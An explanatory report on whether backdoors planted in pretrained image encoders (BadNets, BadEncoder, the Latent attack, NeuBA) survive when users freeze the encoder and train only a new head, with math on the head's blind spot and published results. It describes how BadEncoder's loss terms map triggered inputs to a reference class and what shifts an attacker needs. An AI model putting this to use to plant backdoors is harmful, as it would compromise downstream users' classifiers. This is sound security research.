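# Backdoor persistence under linear probing and frozen-feature transfer

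## What is a backdoored encoder, and what does it mean to train only a new head?

A backdoored encoder is a pretrained neural network in which an attacker planted a hidden response before its release. It works like any other encoder on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, its output shifts in a way the attacker chose. Many people who download encoders leave the weights unchanged and train only a small classifier, called a head, on top with their own clean data. Whether the backdoor still works after that depends on both the attacker's encoder and the user's head.

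Suppose a user wants to classify photographs of single digits from house numbers into ten classes, 0 to 9. She has only a modest number of labelled photographs, so she downloads a pretrained image encoder. The encoder takes an image and returns a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers (say 512) that summarises the image. Pretraining on a large image collection, often without labels, tends to give similar images similar vectors. The vector doesn't specify which digit is in the image, so the user trains a head, a small classifier that takes the feature vector and returns ten scores, one per digit. The digit with the highest score becomes the label.

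If g is the encoder and f the head, the classifier computes f(g(x)) for an image x. The simplest head is a single linear layer, f(g(x)) = W·g(x) + b, where W is a 10 × 512 table of weights and b holds ten offsets. In this example the user trains 5,130 numbers, while the encoder may hold many millions.

### The backdoor, the trigger and the target class

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described a network that matches an honestly trained one on the user's validation data but misbehaves on inputs with a secret property chosen by the attacker, called the backdoor trigger. One of the paper's classifiers for US street signs labeled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign had a special sticker on it. The target class is the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists *BadNets* as the first backdoor poisoning attack.

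To backdoor a complete classifier, the attacker stamps the trigger on some training images, changes their labels to the target class, and trains the classifier on them. An encoder has no labels to falsify, so its backdoor has to act on the features. For example, the attacker can train the encoder to map a photograph of a seven with a white square in the corner to a particular vector instead of one typical of sevens. This mapping from triggered inputs to feature vectors is called the trigger pathway. In the best-known vision attack, *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), the encoder maps triggered inputs to the features of a reference input, which is an example of the target class that the attacker has collected, for instance from the internet.

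### Who controls what

Jia and colleagues consider two attackers. The first is a provider who pretrains an encoder and plants the backdoor before sharing it. The second modifies someone else's clean encoder and republishes it, for example on GitHub. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, add a data supplier who slips poisoned images into an honest provider's pretraining set. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) cites a demonstration by Carlini and Terzis in which poisoning 0.01% of the dataset was enough for this kind of attack.

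The attacker has no influence on training after the encoder is released. The user chooses the classes and the head's architecture, collects and labels the images, and trains the head. Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker never sees this data and cannot interfere with the training, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know how the user trains. The attack can then succeed only when the classifier is in use and someone gives it an input that carries the trigger.

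The attacker can still guess the downstream task. Choosing a picture of the digit one as a reference input makes sense only if the attacker expects a task with a class for ones. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) call such an attacker "task-conditioned", meaning one who anticipates the kind of task and the meaning of the target class well enough to gather a small, similar dataset, such as public chest X-rays for pneumonia detection. This knowledge gives the attacker no control over the head.

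In this setting, the user's own data is clean, so the head is trained on no triggered images. Zhang and colleagues also study attackers who poison the downstream dataset, with or without also poisoning the encoder. In those attacks, the head can learn directly to associate the trigger with a label.

### How much of the network the user changes

Users adapt encoders in several ways, and papers name these methods inconsistently. For a backdoor, the important difference between them is whether the encoder still gives each input the same feature vector as it did at release.

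| Regime | What the user trains | Are the encoder's features unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | One linear layer | Yes |
| Multilayer head on frozen features | A small network of several layers | Yes |
| Partial unfreezing | The head and some encoder layers, usually the last ones | No |
| Low-rank adapters | The head and small added matrices inside the encoder | No |
| Full fine-tuning | The head and every encoder weight | No |

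Linear probing and training a multilayer head are both frozen-feature transfer, but results from one may not hold for the other, because a multilayer head can draw curved boundaries between classes and a linear head cannot. *BadEncoder* used a head with two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 neurons, and Zhang and colleagues used a three-layer head. Their results are evidence about frozen encoders in general, but only indirect evidence about linear probing.

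Partial unfreezing usually starts from the output end, because early layers are thought to hold general visual features and late layers more specialised ones. In gradual unfreezing, a popular schedule, the user trains the last layer for one epoch (one pass through the data), then unfreezes the layer before it, and continues backwards. The result can be close to full fine-tuning. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, describes one comparison on lung scans in which gradual unfreezing ended up training all but about 22,000 of 46.3 million parameters.

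Adapters add a small number of trainable parameters to an encoder and leave its original weights fixed. A standard adapter receives a layer's output h and passes on h + U·σ(D·h), where D reduces h to a few dimensions, σ is a nonlinear function and U expands the result again. The user trains only D and U, which are typically 0.5 to 8% of the size of the full model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to a fixed weight matrix W. In one LoRA run by Jin and colleagues, the user's training updated 2.54% of the parameters. With both methods, the encoder's features change because every input also passes through the added parameters, so adapters count here as a form of partial unfreezing.

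### Why users freeze encoders

Zhang and colleagues designed their study around users with modest devices and small training sets, who cannot train a large network from scratch. Often they cannot fully fine-tune one either, because the gradients for the whole network (the quantities used to update each weight) may not fit in memory. So they train only the last few layers, or just the head. Freezing the encoder also saves computation if the images don't vary during training, because users can run each image through the encoder once, store the vector, and fit the head to the stored vectors. These users tend to get their encoders from platforms such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model.

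The lung-scan comparison shows the scale of training involved. The task was to judge whether nodules were malignant, using 6,163 three-dimensional image patches and 20 epochs of training on one graphics processor.

| Strategy | Parameters in training at the end | GPU memory allocated | Time | Best validation AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 131,329 | 0.193 GB | 26 min | 0.595 |
| Gradual unfreezing | 46,264,321 | 0.604 GB | 61 min | 0.875 |
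| Full fine-tuning | 46,286,401 | 0.723 GB | 73 min | 0.900 |

AUC measures how well a classifier ranks malignant cases above benign ones; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Linear probing took about a quarter of the memory and a third of the time, but it was close to useless on this task because the frozen features did not suit lung nodules, and a linear head cannot correct that. One dataset does not justify a general conclusion, and according to the same review, full fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing where the pretrained features already fit the task. With few labels, a small head is also less able to overfit, meaning to memorise the training examples instead of learning the classes.

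Freezing the encoder is common but far from universal. Jin and colleagues observe that full fine-tuning remains usual for moderately sized vision encoders and in specialised fields. Users with enough money and data often unfreeze the encoder to improve accuracy rather than security.

### Measuring whether an attack worked

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker needs it to stay high because users check it before accepting a model.

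Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images that the classifier assigns to the target class, such as "one", after the experimenter stamps the trigger on them. Baseline ASR is the same measurement on a classifier built from a clean encoder. It shows how often the triggered images would be assigned to the target class without a backdoor.

Even with a clean encoder, a classifier can assign triggered images to the target class very often. Jia and colleagues measured this baseline on four datasets, using a white square of 10 × 10 pixels as the trigger on images of 32 × 32. It was 10.38% on STL10 and 12.30% on CIFAR10, which each have ten classes of animals and vehicles, so both were near the 10% that evenly spread predictions would give. On GTSRB, which has 43 kinds of traffic sign, it was 2.79% or 1.67%, depending on the pretraining dataset. But on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits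 like those in the running example, it was 37.53% after pretraining on CIFAR10 and 46.11% after pretraining on STL10.

Jia and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance, because their target was the digit one, the most common class in SVHN. The imbalance probably contributes in two ways. Their ASR counts every triggered test image, including those that show a one, so correct labels on those images count as attack successes. The clean classifiers were also poor at the task, with accuracies of only 58.50% and 55.35%, and an unsure classifier tends to predict the most common class. The backdoor raised the ASR on SVHN by about 62 and 52 percentage points, to 99.14% and 97.64%. A weaker attack with an ASR of 45% on this dataset might have had no effect at all. This problem is still relevant because *BackdoorIDS* (2026) uses the same pairing of a CIFAR10 encoder with an SVHN classifier as a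 test case.

Other definitions of ASR address part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues exclude test inputs that already belong to the target class. Jin and colleagues go further and use a flip rate, the share of inputs from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target only when the trigger is present. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 digit images, 300 are ones, the target class is one, and the trigger has no effect. If the classifier labels 270 of the ones correctly and mistakes 130 other digits for ones, the ASR is 40% over all the images and about 19% over the 700 images of other digits, and the flip rate is zero.

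Real experiments produce gaps of this size. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with two classes, tumour and no tumour, Jin and colleagues tested an older method called the Latent attack after full fine-tuning of a ResNet50 (a standard image network). With "no tumour" as the target, it reached an ASR of 57.02% and a flip rate of 1.89%. Nearly all of the images counted as successes either had no tumour or would have been classified that way without the trigger. The baseline is still needed alongside the flip rate, because a white square that hides part of a digit can flip some predictions even on a clean encoder, and only a comparison with a clean encoder shows how many.

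### A surviving pathway and a failed attack

Suppose the user in the running example has downloaded a backdoored encoder and frozen it. The encoder still maps triggered photographs to the feature vector that the attacker intended, but the predicted digit depends on W and b, which the user fitted to her own clean photographs. The attack succeeds if the head classifies this vector as a one. If the head classifies it as a seven instead, the ASR for "one" is close to zero, even though the trigger pathway is unchanged and the classifier fails whenever the white square appears.

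Jia and colleagues recognized this difficulty when they designed their attack. They write that making triggered inputs resemble the reference input "alone does not guarantee" the target class, because the downstream classifier may misclassify the reference input. Their default experiments use reference inputs that the classifier labels correctly, but an attacker without access to the head cannot ensure this.

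*BadNets* had already distinguished targeted attacks, which aim for a label the attacker chooses, from untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer. For attacks on a user who adapts a downloaded model to new classes, Gu and colleagues set only the weaker, untargeted goal that a triggered input get a different label from the one an honestly trained model would give. They retrained a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones, and the trigger lowered its accuracy by 25% on average. Accuracy on triggered images measures this kind of damage, which the ASR for a single chosen label can miss.

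## Why does freezing the encoder preserve the trigger's features, and when does that matter to the new head?

Write φ(x) for the encoder's feature vector, w_k for the row of the head's weight table W that belongs to label k, and b_k for that label's offset. Each label's score, also called its logit, is w_k·φ(x) + b_k, and the linear head from the house-number example picks the highest:

prediction = argmax over k of w_k·φ(x) + b_k

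Training the head changes w_k and b_k but not φ, which depends only on the encoder's frozen weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write linear probing as a pair of differential equations in which the head moves from a random or zero starting point towards lower loss and the encoder's rate of change is zero. The encoder therefore computes the same features for every input after training as before, including triggered images that weren't in the user's dataset, whatever data, loss or learning rate she chose. Full fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, and in the simulations of *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) it distorted the pretrained features from the start.

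Some attacks depend on the user freezing the encoder. Jin and colleagues describe the Latent attack as planting the backdoor in encoder layers that the attacker assumes the user will freeze.

The user is also unlikely to notice the backdoor from her clean data. Jia and colleagues train their backdoored encoder with a penalty, the utility loss, that keeps its features for clean images close to those of the original clean encoder. A head trained on those features should therefore be much like one trained on the original encoder's features.

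If the encoder gives two inputs exactly the same feature vector, any head, linear or multilayer, gives both the same label. So if an attacker makes triggered sevens indistinguishable from clean sevens in feature space, no head can reject the triggered sevens and accept the clean ones. Attacks rarely achieve an exact match, so the head's response to an approximate match also matters.

### When "frozen" features change anyway

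All of this assumes that the user runs the same encoder on the same input, but common training code can change either one.

The usual cause is batch normalisation, a layer found in many image networks. It turns an activation a (an intermediate number inside the network) into γ·(a − μ)/σ + β. The scale γ and shift β are ordinary weights, but μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation computed from data. In training mode, the layer computes μ and σ from the current batch of images and also blends them into stored running averages. In evaluation mode, it uses the stored averages without updating them.

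In PyTorch, a user freezes a weight by switching off its gradient. Batch normalization's running averages have no gradient, so this doesn't stop them from changing. *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* (Chilamkurthy, 2017), PyTorch's own introduction to the subject, shows how to use a network as a "fixed feature extractor". Its code switches off the gradients for everything except the last layer, then puts the whole network in training mode at the start of each epoch. In the PyTorch forum thread *Is it necessary to set BatchNorm to eval mode when we finetune*, a reply to a question about this code confirmed that the running averages still update. The person replying was unsure whether this was a mistake, and guessed that it might help if the new images had different statistics.

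The drift can be fast because, by default, PyTorch keeps 90% of the old average and takes 10% from each new batch. The tutorial has about 240 training images in batches of four, or about 60 batches per epoch, so after one epoch the averages from pretraining have a weight of only 0.9^60, or about 0.002. This probably does little harm in the tutorial, because its photographs of ants and bees come from ImageNet, the dataset used to pretrain the network. House numbers or tissue images could move the averages much further.

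When the user's images change a batch-normalization layer's mean μ and standard deviation σ, the change could weaken or strengthen a backdoor. Suppose the layer has scale γ = 1, shift β = 0, μ = 2 and σ = 1, and one activation is 3 for an ordinary image and 7 for the same image with the trigger. The layer outputs 1 and 5, a gap of 4. If the user's images move μ to 3 and σ to 2, it outputs 0 and 2, and the gap falls to 2. If σ had fallen instead, the gap would have widened. Later layers transform the change further, so the user would have to measure the effect on the backdoor.

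Facebook's *main_lincls.py*, a linear-probing script for encoders pretrained with the MoCo method, avoids this drift by keeping the whole network in evaluation mode while the head trains. According to a code comment, "it is not legitimate to change any part of the pre-trained model" under this protocol. After the first epoch, the script compares every stored value outside the last layer with the released file and stops if any differ. The course notes *Transfer Learning* also recommend keeping the encoder in evaluation mode, with the head in training mode. Storing the features once to save computation, as in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026), avoids the drift too, because the encoder never runs during head training.

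Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, also depends on the mode. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) examined released code for probing an encoder of brain recordings and found that the code ran the frozen encoder with dropout on. The random variation this added to the encoder's output was 2.3 times as large as the output's normal variation across recording windows. Training on that much noise can change the head considerably. But dropout makes no lasting change to the encoder, so the trigger pathway returns to its released state once the user switches to evaluation mode.

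Preprocessing changes the input instead of the encoder. Chilamkurthy's code for test images resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224, which removes 16 pixels from each edge of a square image. The crop can remove part or all of a patch in the bottom right corner, which Jia and colleagues give as an example of a trigger. Their square of 10 × 10 pixels on a 32 × 32 image would grow to 80 × 80 after resizing, and the crop would leave 64 × 64. A square of 50 × 50 pixels in the corner of a 1,000 × 1,000 photograph would shrink to about 13 × 13 and disappear completely. Resizing may also make a trigger that survives the crop look different from the one the attacker trained on. Preprocessing is still weak protection, because the standard steps are public and an attacker can place the trigger nearer the centre.

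### The head's blind spot

If the encoder is truly fixed, only the head's behavior remains uncertain. The user trained the head only on clean features, so its response to a triggered input depends on how much that training determines its weights along the direction the trigger moves the features.

The usual training loss is cross-entropy. The head turns its logits into probabilities, p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_k is the logit of label k, and the loss for an image with label y is −log p_y(x). One step of gradient descent on one image, with learning rate η, changes the weights as follows:

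w_k ← w_k + η·(t_k − p_k(x))·φ(x)

Here t_k is 1 if k is the image's correct label and 0 otherwise. The step adds some of the image's feature vector to the weights of the correct label and subtracts some from the weights of all the others. Every update to w_k is thus a number multiplied by a clean feature vector, or a weighted sum of such vectors when the user trains in batches. After any number of steps,

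w_k(final) = w_k(initial) + Σ_i c_ki·φ(x_i)

where the sum runs over the training images and the c_ki are numbers that depend on the course of training.

If a unit vector u is orthogonal to every clean feature vector, so that u·φ(x_i) = 0 for every training image, then taking the dot product of both sides with u makes the sum vanish and leaves u·w_k(final) = u·w_k(initial). The part of w_k along u therefore keeps its initial value however long the user trains. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) make the same argument for a squared-error loss in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, and point out that it also covers momentum, where each step reuses part of the previous one.

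If a trigger adds s·u to an image's features, it changes the logit of label k by s times u·w_k(initial). This change is zero if the head's weights started at zero, and random if they started at random values. Facebook's script draws the initial weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the difference between two labels' weights along u is typically about 0.014. To overturn a lead of 3 in the logits, the trigger would have to move the features by roughly 200 units, and the difference would also need the right sign.

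Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, reduces the leftover component but never gives it a useful direction. At 0.001% shrinkage per step, about 90% of the component remains after 10,000 steps, while at 0.1% almost none remains. Facebook's script uses no weight decay by default.

### How far the blind spot exists in practice

This idealisation is most accurate for users with little data. If the user stores 200 feature vectors of length 512, the subspace orthogonal to all of them has at least 312 dimensions. With thousands of images, the clean features may leave no direction exactly unused, but some will still be nearly unused. If clean features vary a hundred times less along u than along other directions, each update is roughly a hundred times smaller along u, so the initial weights along u can persist for a long time.

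The choice of optimiser also matters, because Adam and similar adaptive methods divide each coordinate of the gradient by a running measure of its size, which can give the update a component outside the span of the clean feature vectors. Suppose all clean feature vectors are multiples of (3, 1), so that (1, −3) is an unused direction. Plain gradient descent only ever adds multiples of (3, 1). Adam's first step has the same size in both coordinates, so it adds a multiple of (1, 1), which has a component along (1, −3). For linear regression, *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) describes the error outside the span of the data as growing during training and then levelling off. But if the unused direction is a single coordinate that is zero for every clean image, its gradient is always zero, so Adam, like plain gradient descent, leaves its weight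 unchanged.

A result in Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, shows that a head can ignore a trigger even when clean data vary in every direction. Most of that work is about poisoned training data, but one corollary covers a linear classifier trained on clean data. In their model, two classes form bell-shaped clouds around opposite means. Let S be the distance from either mean to the midpoint, D the size of the trigger's shift (both in units of the noise within a class), and ρ the alignment between the shift and the difference between the classes, from −1 (straight towards the target class) to 1 (straight away from it). The share of triggered inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class is then

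ASR = N(−S − D·ρ)

where N(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. With S = 2 and ρ = 0, the ASR is 2.3%, the classifier's ordinary error rate, however large the shift. With ρ = −0.5, it is 50% at D = 4 and 97.7% at D = 8. The formula assumes unlimited training data and a squared-error loss. With a finite dataset the weights contain estimation errors, and a very large shift can turn a small error into a changed label. But it identifies what an attacker needs from a linear head, which is a shift with some component towards the target class. An attacker who controls the encoder can train for one.

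As in a linear head, the first-layer weights of a multilayer head keep their initial values along u, because the update to each neuron is a multiple of a clean feature vector. The later layers then turn the neurons' random responses into a label, which is much harder to predict than a linear head's. This applies to the heads that Jia and colleagues used.

*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, presents a similar-sounding idea in a different space. It studies training in which every weight can change, and compares the gradients from backdoor examples with those from clean examples. If the two sets of gradients are orthogonal, clean training doesn't change the network's output on triggered inputs. In that setting, the network has already learned to give those inputs the attacker's label, so orthogonality preserves a working backdoor.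 A new head has had no such training, so orthogonality preserves only its random starting weights.

### A worked example with three features

A classifier with two labels, A and B, and only three features shows the difference between moving features somewhere unfamiliar and moving them somewhere the head already recognises. Both biases are zero, and after training the weights are

w_A = (2, −2, 0.05) and w_B = (−2, 2, −0.03)

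A typical class-A image has features (1, 0, 0) and a typical class-B image has (0, 1, 0). The third feature is zero for every clean image, so training changed only the first two weights of each label. The third weights, 0.05 and −0.03, are still at their random initial values.

| Input | Features | Logit of A | Logit of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean class-B image | (0, 1, 0) | −2 | 2 | B |
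| Trigger adds 5 to the third feature | (0, 1, 5) | −1.75 | 1.85 | B |
| Trigger adds 60 to the third feature | (0, 1, 60) | 1.0 | 0.2 | A |
| Trigger moves the features to (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | −2 | A |

Clean images here have feature values of 0 or 1, so adding 5 to the third feature is a large change that a monitor checking the features could easily detect. But the label stays B, because each unit added to that feature narrows the gap between the two logits by only 0.08. The clean image starts with a gap of 4, so the label flips only when the shift exceeds 50.

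At 60 the attack seems to work, but only because of the initial weights. If the user had retrained from another random start and the leftover weights had been −0.05 and 0.03, the same shift would have given the class-B image logits of −5.0 and 3.8, strengthening the B prediction. A class-A image with features (1, 0, 60) would have had logits of −1.0 and −0.2 and been classified as B. The same encoder, trigger and clean data would therefore have sent triggered inputs to the opposite label.

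The last row doesn't depend on the random start. The trigger replaces the image's features with those of a typical class-A image, and the head classifies these as A because it learned to do so from the user's own clean data.

### When all triggered inputs get the same label

A real trigger won't move every image to exactly the same point. Suppose that the features of all triggered inputs lie within a distance r of a point v, and that A is the label with the highest logit at v. For any other label k, the margin at v is

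m_k = (w_A − w_k)·v + b_A − b_k

A triggered input has features v + e, where the error e has length at most r. Its margin is m_k + (w_A − w_k)·e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never more negative than minus the product of their lengths, so this margin is at least m_k − r·‖w_A − w_k‖, where ‖w_A − w_k‖ is the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. Every triggered input therefore receives label A if

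m_k > r·‖w_A − w_k‖ for every label k other than A

Dividing m_k by ‖w_A − w_k‖ gives the distance from v to the boundary between A and k. *DeepFool* (2015) uses this distance to find the smallest change that makes a linear classifier switch labels. The triggered inputs all share one label if every such boundary is more than r away from v.

In the three-feature example with v = (1, 0, 0), the margin is 4 and the length of (4, −4, 0.08) is about 5.66, so r can be up to about 0.707. If the trigger moves an image only as far as (0.6, 0.4, 0), at a distance of 0.57 from v, the logits are 0.4 and −0.4 and the label is still A. At (0.45, 0.55, 0), 0.78 from v, they are −0.2 and 0.2, and the label is B. Some points outside the radius are still classified as A. For example, (1, 0, 10) is ten units away, but it differs from v only in the third feature, where the weights are tiny. The condition is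 therefore sufficient for a common label, but not necessary.

Doubling all of the new head's weights and biases doesn't change its predictions, so only the position of the boundaries matters. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss without weight decay slowly approaches the direction of the maximum-margin solution. With two classes, this is the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The user's training therefore helps an attacker whose triggered features land among the clean class-A examples, because those features benefit from that distance as much as the clean examples do. Longer training makes the attack harder if the trigger shifts features along a direction that the user's data doesn't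 use. The weights along that direction keep their initial values while the trained weights grow, so overturning a clean label takes a larger shift.

The inequality also does not show whether A is the label the attacker wanted, so the ASR can be near zero even when the triggered features cluster very tightly.

### What the attacker can count on

A shift along an unused direction u gives the attacker the least control. A small shift usually leaves the predicted label unchanged, while a very large one sends every input to the label whose initial weights have the largest component along u. With ten digits and random starting weights, this is the attacker's digit one time in ten. Retraining the head from a different random start picks a new label at random, and starting from zero weights removes the effect. The attacker can improve the odds only by adding a component to the shift along a direction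 where clean training determines the head's weights.

Collapsing triggered inputs to an arbitrary point makes their labels more consistent. The attacker trains the encoder to map every triggered input close to a fixed feature vector chosen without knowing the downstream task. NeuBA does this with a separate vector for each trigger. If the collapse is tight enough for the margin condition, all inputs with the same trigger get the same label. That label depends on the user's data and, where the point has a component along unused directions, also on her initial weights. For any one head, the attack success rate for a chosen label is then likely to be close to 0% or 100%, which an average over several heads can hide.

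An attacker who imitates a known class chooses where the triggered features land by using a reference input from that class, as Jia and colleagues do. The user's clean training then helps the attacker, because it raises the target label's logit in the region where those features land. The attack succeeds without any control over the head if the user's task includes the target class, her head labels the reference input correctly, and the triggered features are close enough to those of the reference input. Training the head from a new random start is unlikely to stop it.

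## What have vision experiments found when only the head is trained?

A backdoor in an image encoder can keep working almost perfectly when the user trains only a new head. In the main BadEncoder experiments, at least 95% of triggered images received the label the attacker chose. The attacker had changed the encoder's weights to target one downstream class. Older attacks, and attacks that only poison the pretraining data, have done much worse against frozen encoders.

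### A traffic-sign network with new top layers

In 2017, Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in a traffic-sign network would survive reuse. They had trained the network on three classes of US sign, apparently with the version of the backdoor in which a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note causes a random wrong label. When US signs carried the square, the network labelled only 1.3% of them correctly, compared with 82.0% for a network trained without the backdoor.

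They then simulated a user who had clean photographs of Swedish signs in five classes. They kept the convolutional layers, which act as the encoder, and retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch.

| Encoder | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
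| Backdoored, trigger neurons amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The attack was untargeted, so the experiment gives no ASR. Judged by lost accuracy, the backdoor survived in a much weaker form. The trigger had left the US network with almost no correct answers, but it lowered the Swedish network's accuracy by only 13.3 percentage points. Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present, and the same neurons fired in the Swedish network. The effect was weaker because the new layers responded only weakly to those neurons, not because the encoder had stopped detecting the trigger.

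We would expect this from the head's blind spot if those neurons are inactive on clean signs. Gu and colleagues tried to strengthen the signal by multiplying the trigger neurons' input weights by a factor k. The gap between clean and triggered accuracy grew to 23.2 points at k = 20 and levelled off at about 28 points from k = 50, while accuracy on clean signs kept falling. That fall suggests the neurons weren't completely inactive on clean signs, because amplifying an inactive neuron changes nothing. The 25% drop mentioned earlier comes from the k = 20 version, which scored 25.1 points below the honest network on triggered signs.

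### Aiming at a class the user will have

The Latent attack (Yao et al., 2019) aims to make a model assign a chosen label to inputs that contain the trigger. A user who reuses a classifier discards its last layer, which removes any backdoor that depends on that layer. The Latent attack ties the trigger to the features that an intermediate layer computes for the target class, so it needs the user's own task to include that class.

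According to Jia and colleagues, the Latent attack requires a large labelled dataset from the user's task, covering both the target class and the others. They compared it with BadEncoder on an encoder pretrained on CIFAR10, and gave the Latent attacker either 10% or 50% of the test images from the other classes.

| User's task | Baseline ASR | Latent attack, 10% of images | Latent attack, 50% of images | BadEncoder |
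|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2.79% | 7.14% | 12.63% | 98.81% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 37.53% | 0.19% | 24.16% | 99.09% |
| STL10 (animals and vehicles) | 10.38% | 9.63% | 12.77% | 99.59% |

On SVHN, the Latent attack did worse than having no backdoor at all, and on STL10 it made almost no difference. But the comparison put the attack at a disadvantage. Jia and colleagues used a single image of the target class, the same one they used for BadEncoder, although they say the Latent attack needs many. They also had to build a classifier on top of a self-supervised encoder before they could attack it, and Yao and colleagues designed the attack for a different setting. The results show that the Latent attack transfers badly to this setting with one target image, but not how well it would work with as many images as it needs.

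### How BadEncoder trains the trigger into the features

BadEncoder works on the encoder directly and needs no labelled dataset. The attacker starts with a clean encoder φ and trains a copy of it, φ′. This takes a trigger e, a reference input r from the target class, and a collection of unlabelled images x, called the shadow dataset. Writing x ⊕ e for an image with the trigger stamped on it, the three loss terms are

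L0 = −average over x of s(φ′(x ⊕ e), φ′(r))

L1 = −s(φ′(r), φ(r))

L2 = −average over x of s(φ′(x), φ(x))

Here s is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. L0 makes the features of triggered images resemble those of the reference input. L1 keeps the reference input's features where the clean encoder put them, and L2, the utility loss, does the same for ordinary images. The attacker minimises L0 + λ1·L1 + λ2·L2, and Jia and colleagues set both weights to 1 by default.

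φ′ starts as an exact copy of φ, so L1 and L2 begin at or very near their minimum of −1. Almost all of the early gradient therefore comes from L0, and L1 and L2 counteract it only once the encoder's behaviour on clean inputs starts to drift.

L1 keeps the reference input's features close to their original values. L0 depends on the features of both the reference input and the triggered images, so without L1, training could bring them together by moving the reference input's features. Those features might then end up far from those of other images in its class, in a region to which the user's head assigns a different label.

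Jia and colleagues removed one term at a time from an attack on STL10, using an encoder pretrained on CIFAR10.

| Term removed | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| L0 | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| L1 | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| L2 | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Without L0, the ASR is close to the 10.38% baseline, as expected, because nothing trains the encoder to respond to the trigger. The last row is more surprising because the ASR falls below the baseline without L2, which has no direct connection with the trigger. Jia and colleagues explain that the downstream classifier becomes inaccurate without L2 and mislabels the reference input. Training still included L0, so the encoder probably still mapped triggered images close to the reference input despite the low ASR, but the head gave that region another label.

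### BadEncoder's results

For the main experiments, Jia and colleagues pretrained a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, with SimCLR, which trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image (randomly cropped or blurred, for instance) and dissimilar vectors to different images. They then planted the backdoor by training for 200 more epochs with a shadow dataset of 50,000 images and one reference photograph from the internet. To simulate a user, they trained a head with two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 neurons, for 500 epochs.

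They also attacked two encoders that companies had already released. Google's SimCLR encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, and the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions.

| Encoder pretrained on | User's task | Accuracy with clean encoder | Accuracy with backdoored encoder | Baseline ASR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | GTSRB | 81.84% | 82.27% | 2.79% | 98.64% |
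| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 58.50% | 69.32% | 37.53% | 99.14% |
| CIFAR10 | STL10 | 76.14% | 76.18% | 10.38% | 99.73% |
| STL10 | GTSRB | 76.12% | 76.63% | 1.67% | 95.04% |
| STL10 | SVHN | 55.35% | 65.59% | 46.11% | 97.64% |
| STL10 | CIFAR10 | 86.77% | 86.55% | 12.30% | 98.51% |
| ImageNet (Google) | GTSRB | 76.53% | 78.42% | 5.47% | 98.93% |
| ImageNet (Google) | SVHN | 72.55% | 73.77% | 32.28% | 99.93% |
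| ImageNet (Google) | STL10 | 95.66% | 95.68% | 10.24% | 99.99% |
| Image–caption pairs (CLIP) | GTSRB | 82.36% | 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| Image–caption pairs (CLIP) | SVHN | 70.60% | 70.27% | 20.79% | 99.99% |
| Image–caption pairs (CLIP) | STL10 | 97.09% | 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |

Every ASR is at least 51 percentage points above its baseline, and at least 86 points above it on tasks other than SVHN. A user who checks clean accuracy would find nothing wrong. On SVHN, the backdoored versions of the two smaller encoders were over ten points more accurate than the clean ones. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training gave the encoder better features for SVHN's cluttered images. If so, training time explains part of the difference between the clean and backdoored encoders, and a clean encoder trained for another 200 epochs would be a better comparison. The run without L0 amounts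 to this control for STL10, where the extra training alone made little difference to accuracy or ASR.

The user's choices about the head had little effect on the ASR in these tests. Halving or quartering the width of both hidden layers left the ASR at 99.90% on STL10, and training for 100 epochs instead of 500 raised it to 99.96%. Raising the learning rate tenfold had the largest effect, lowering the ASR to 93.96%.

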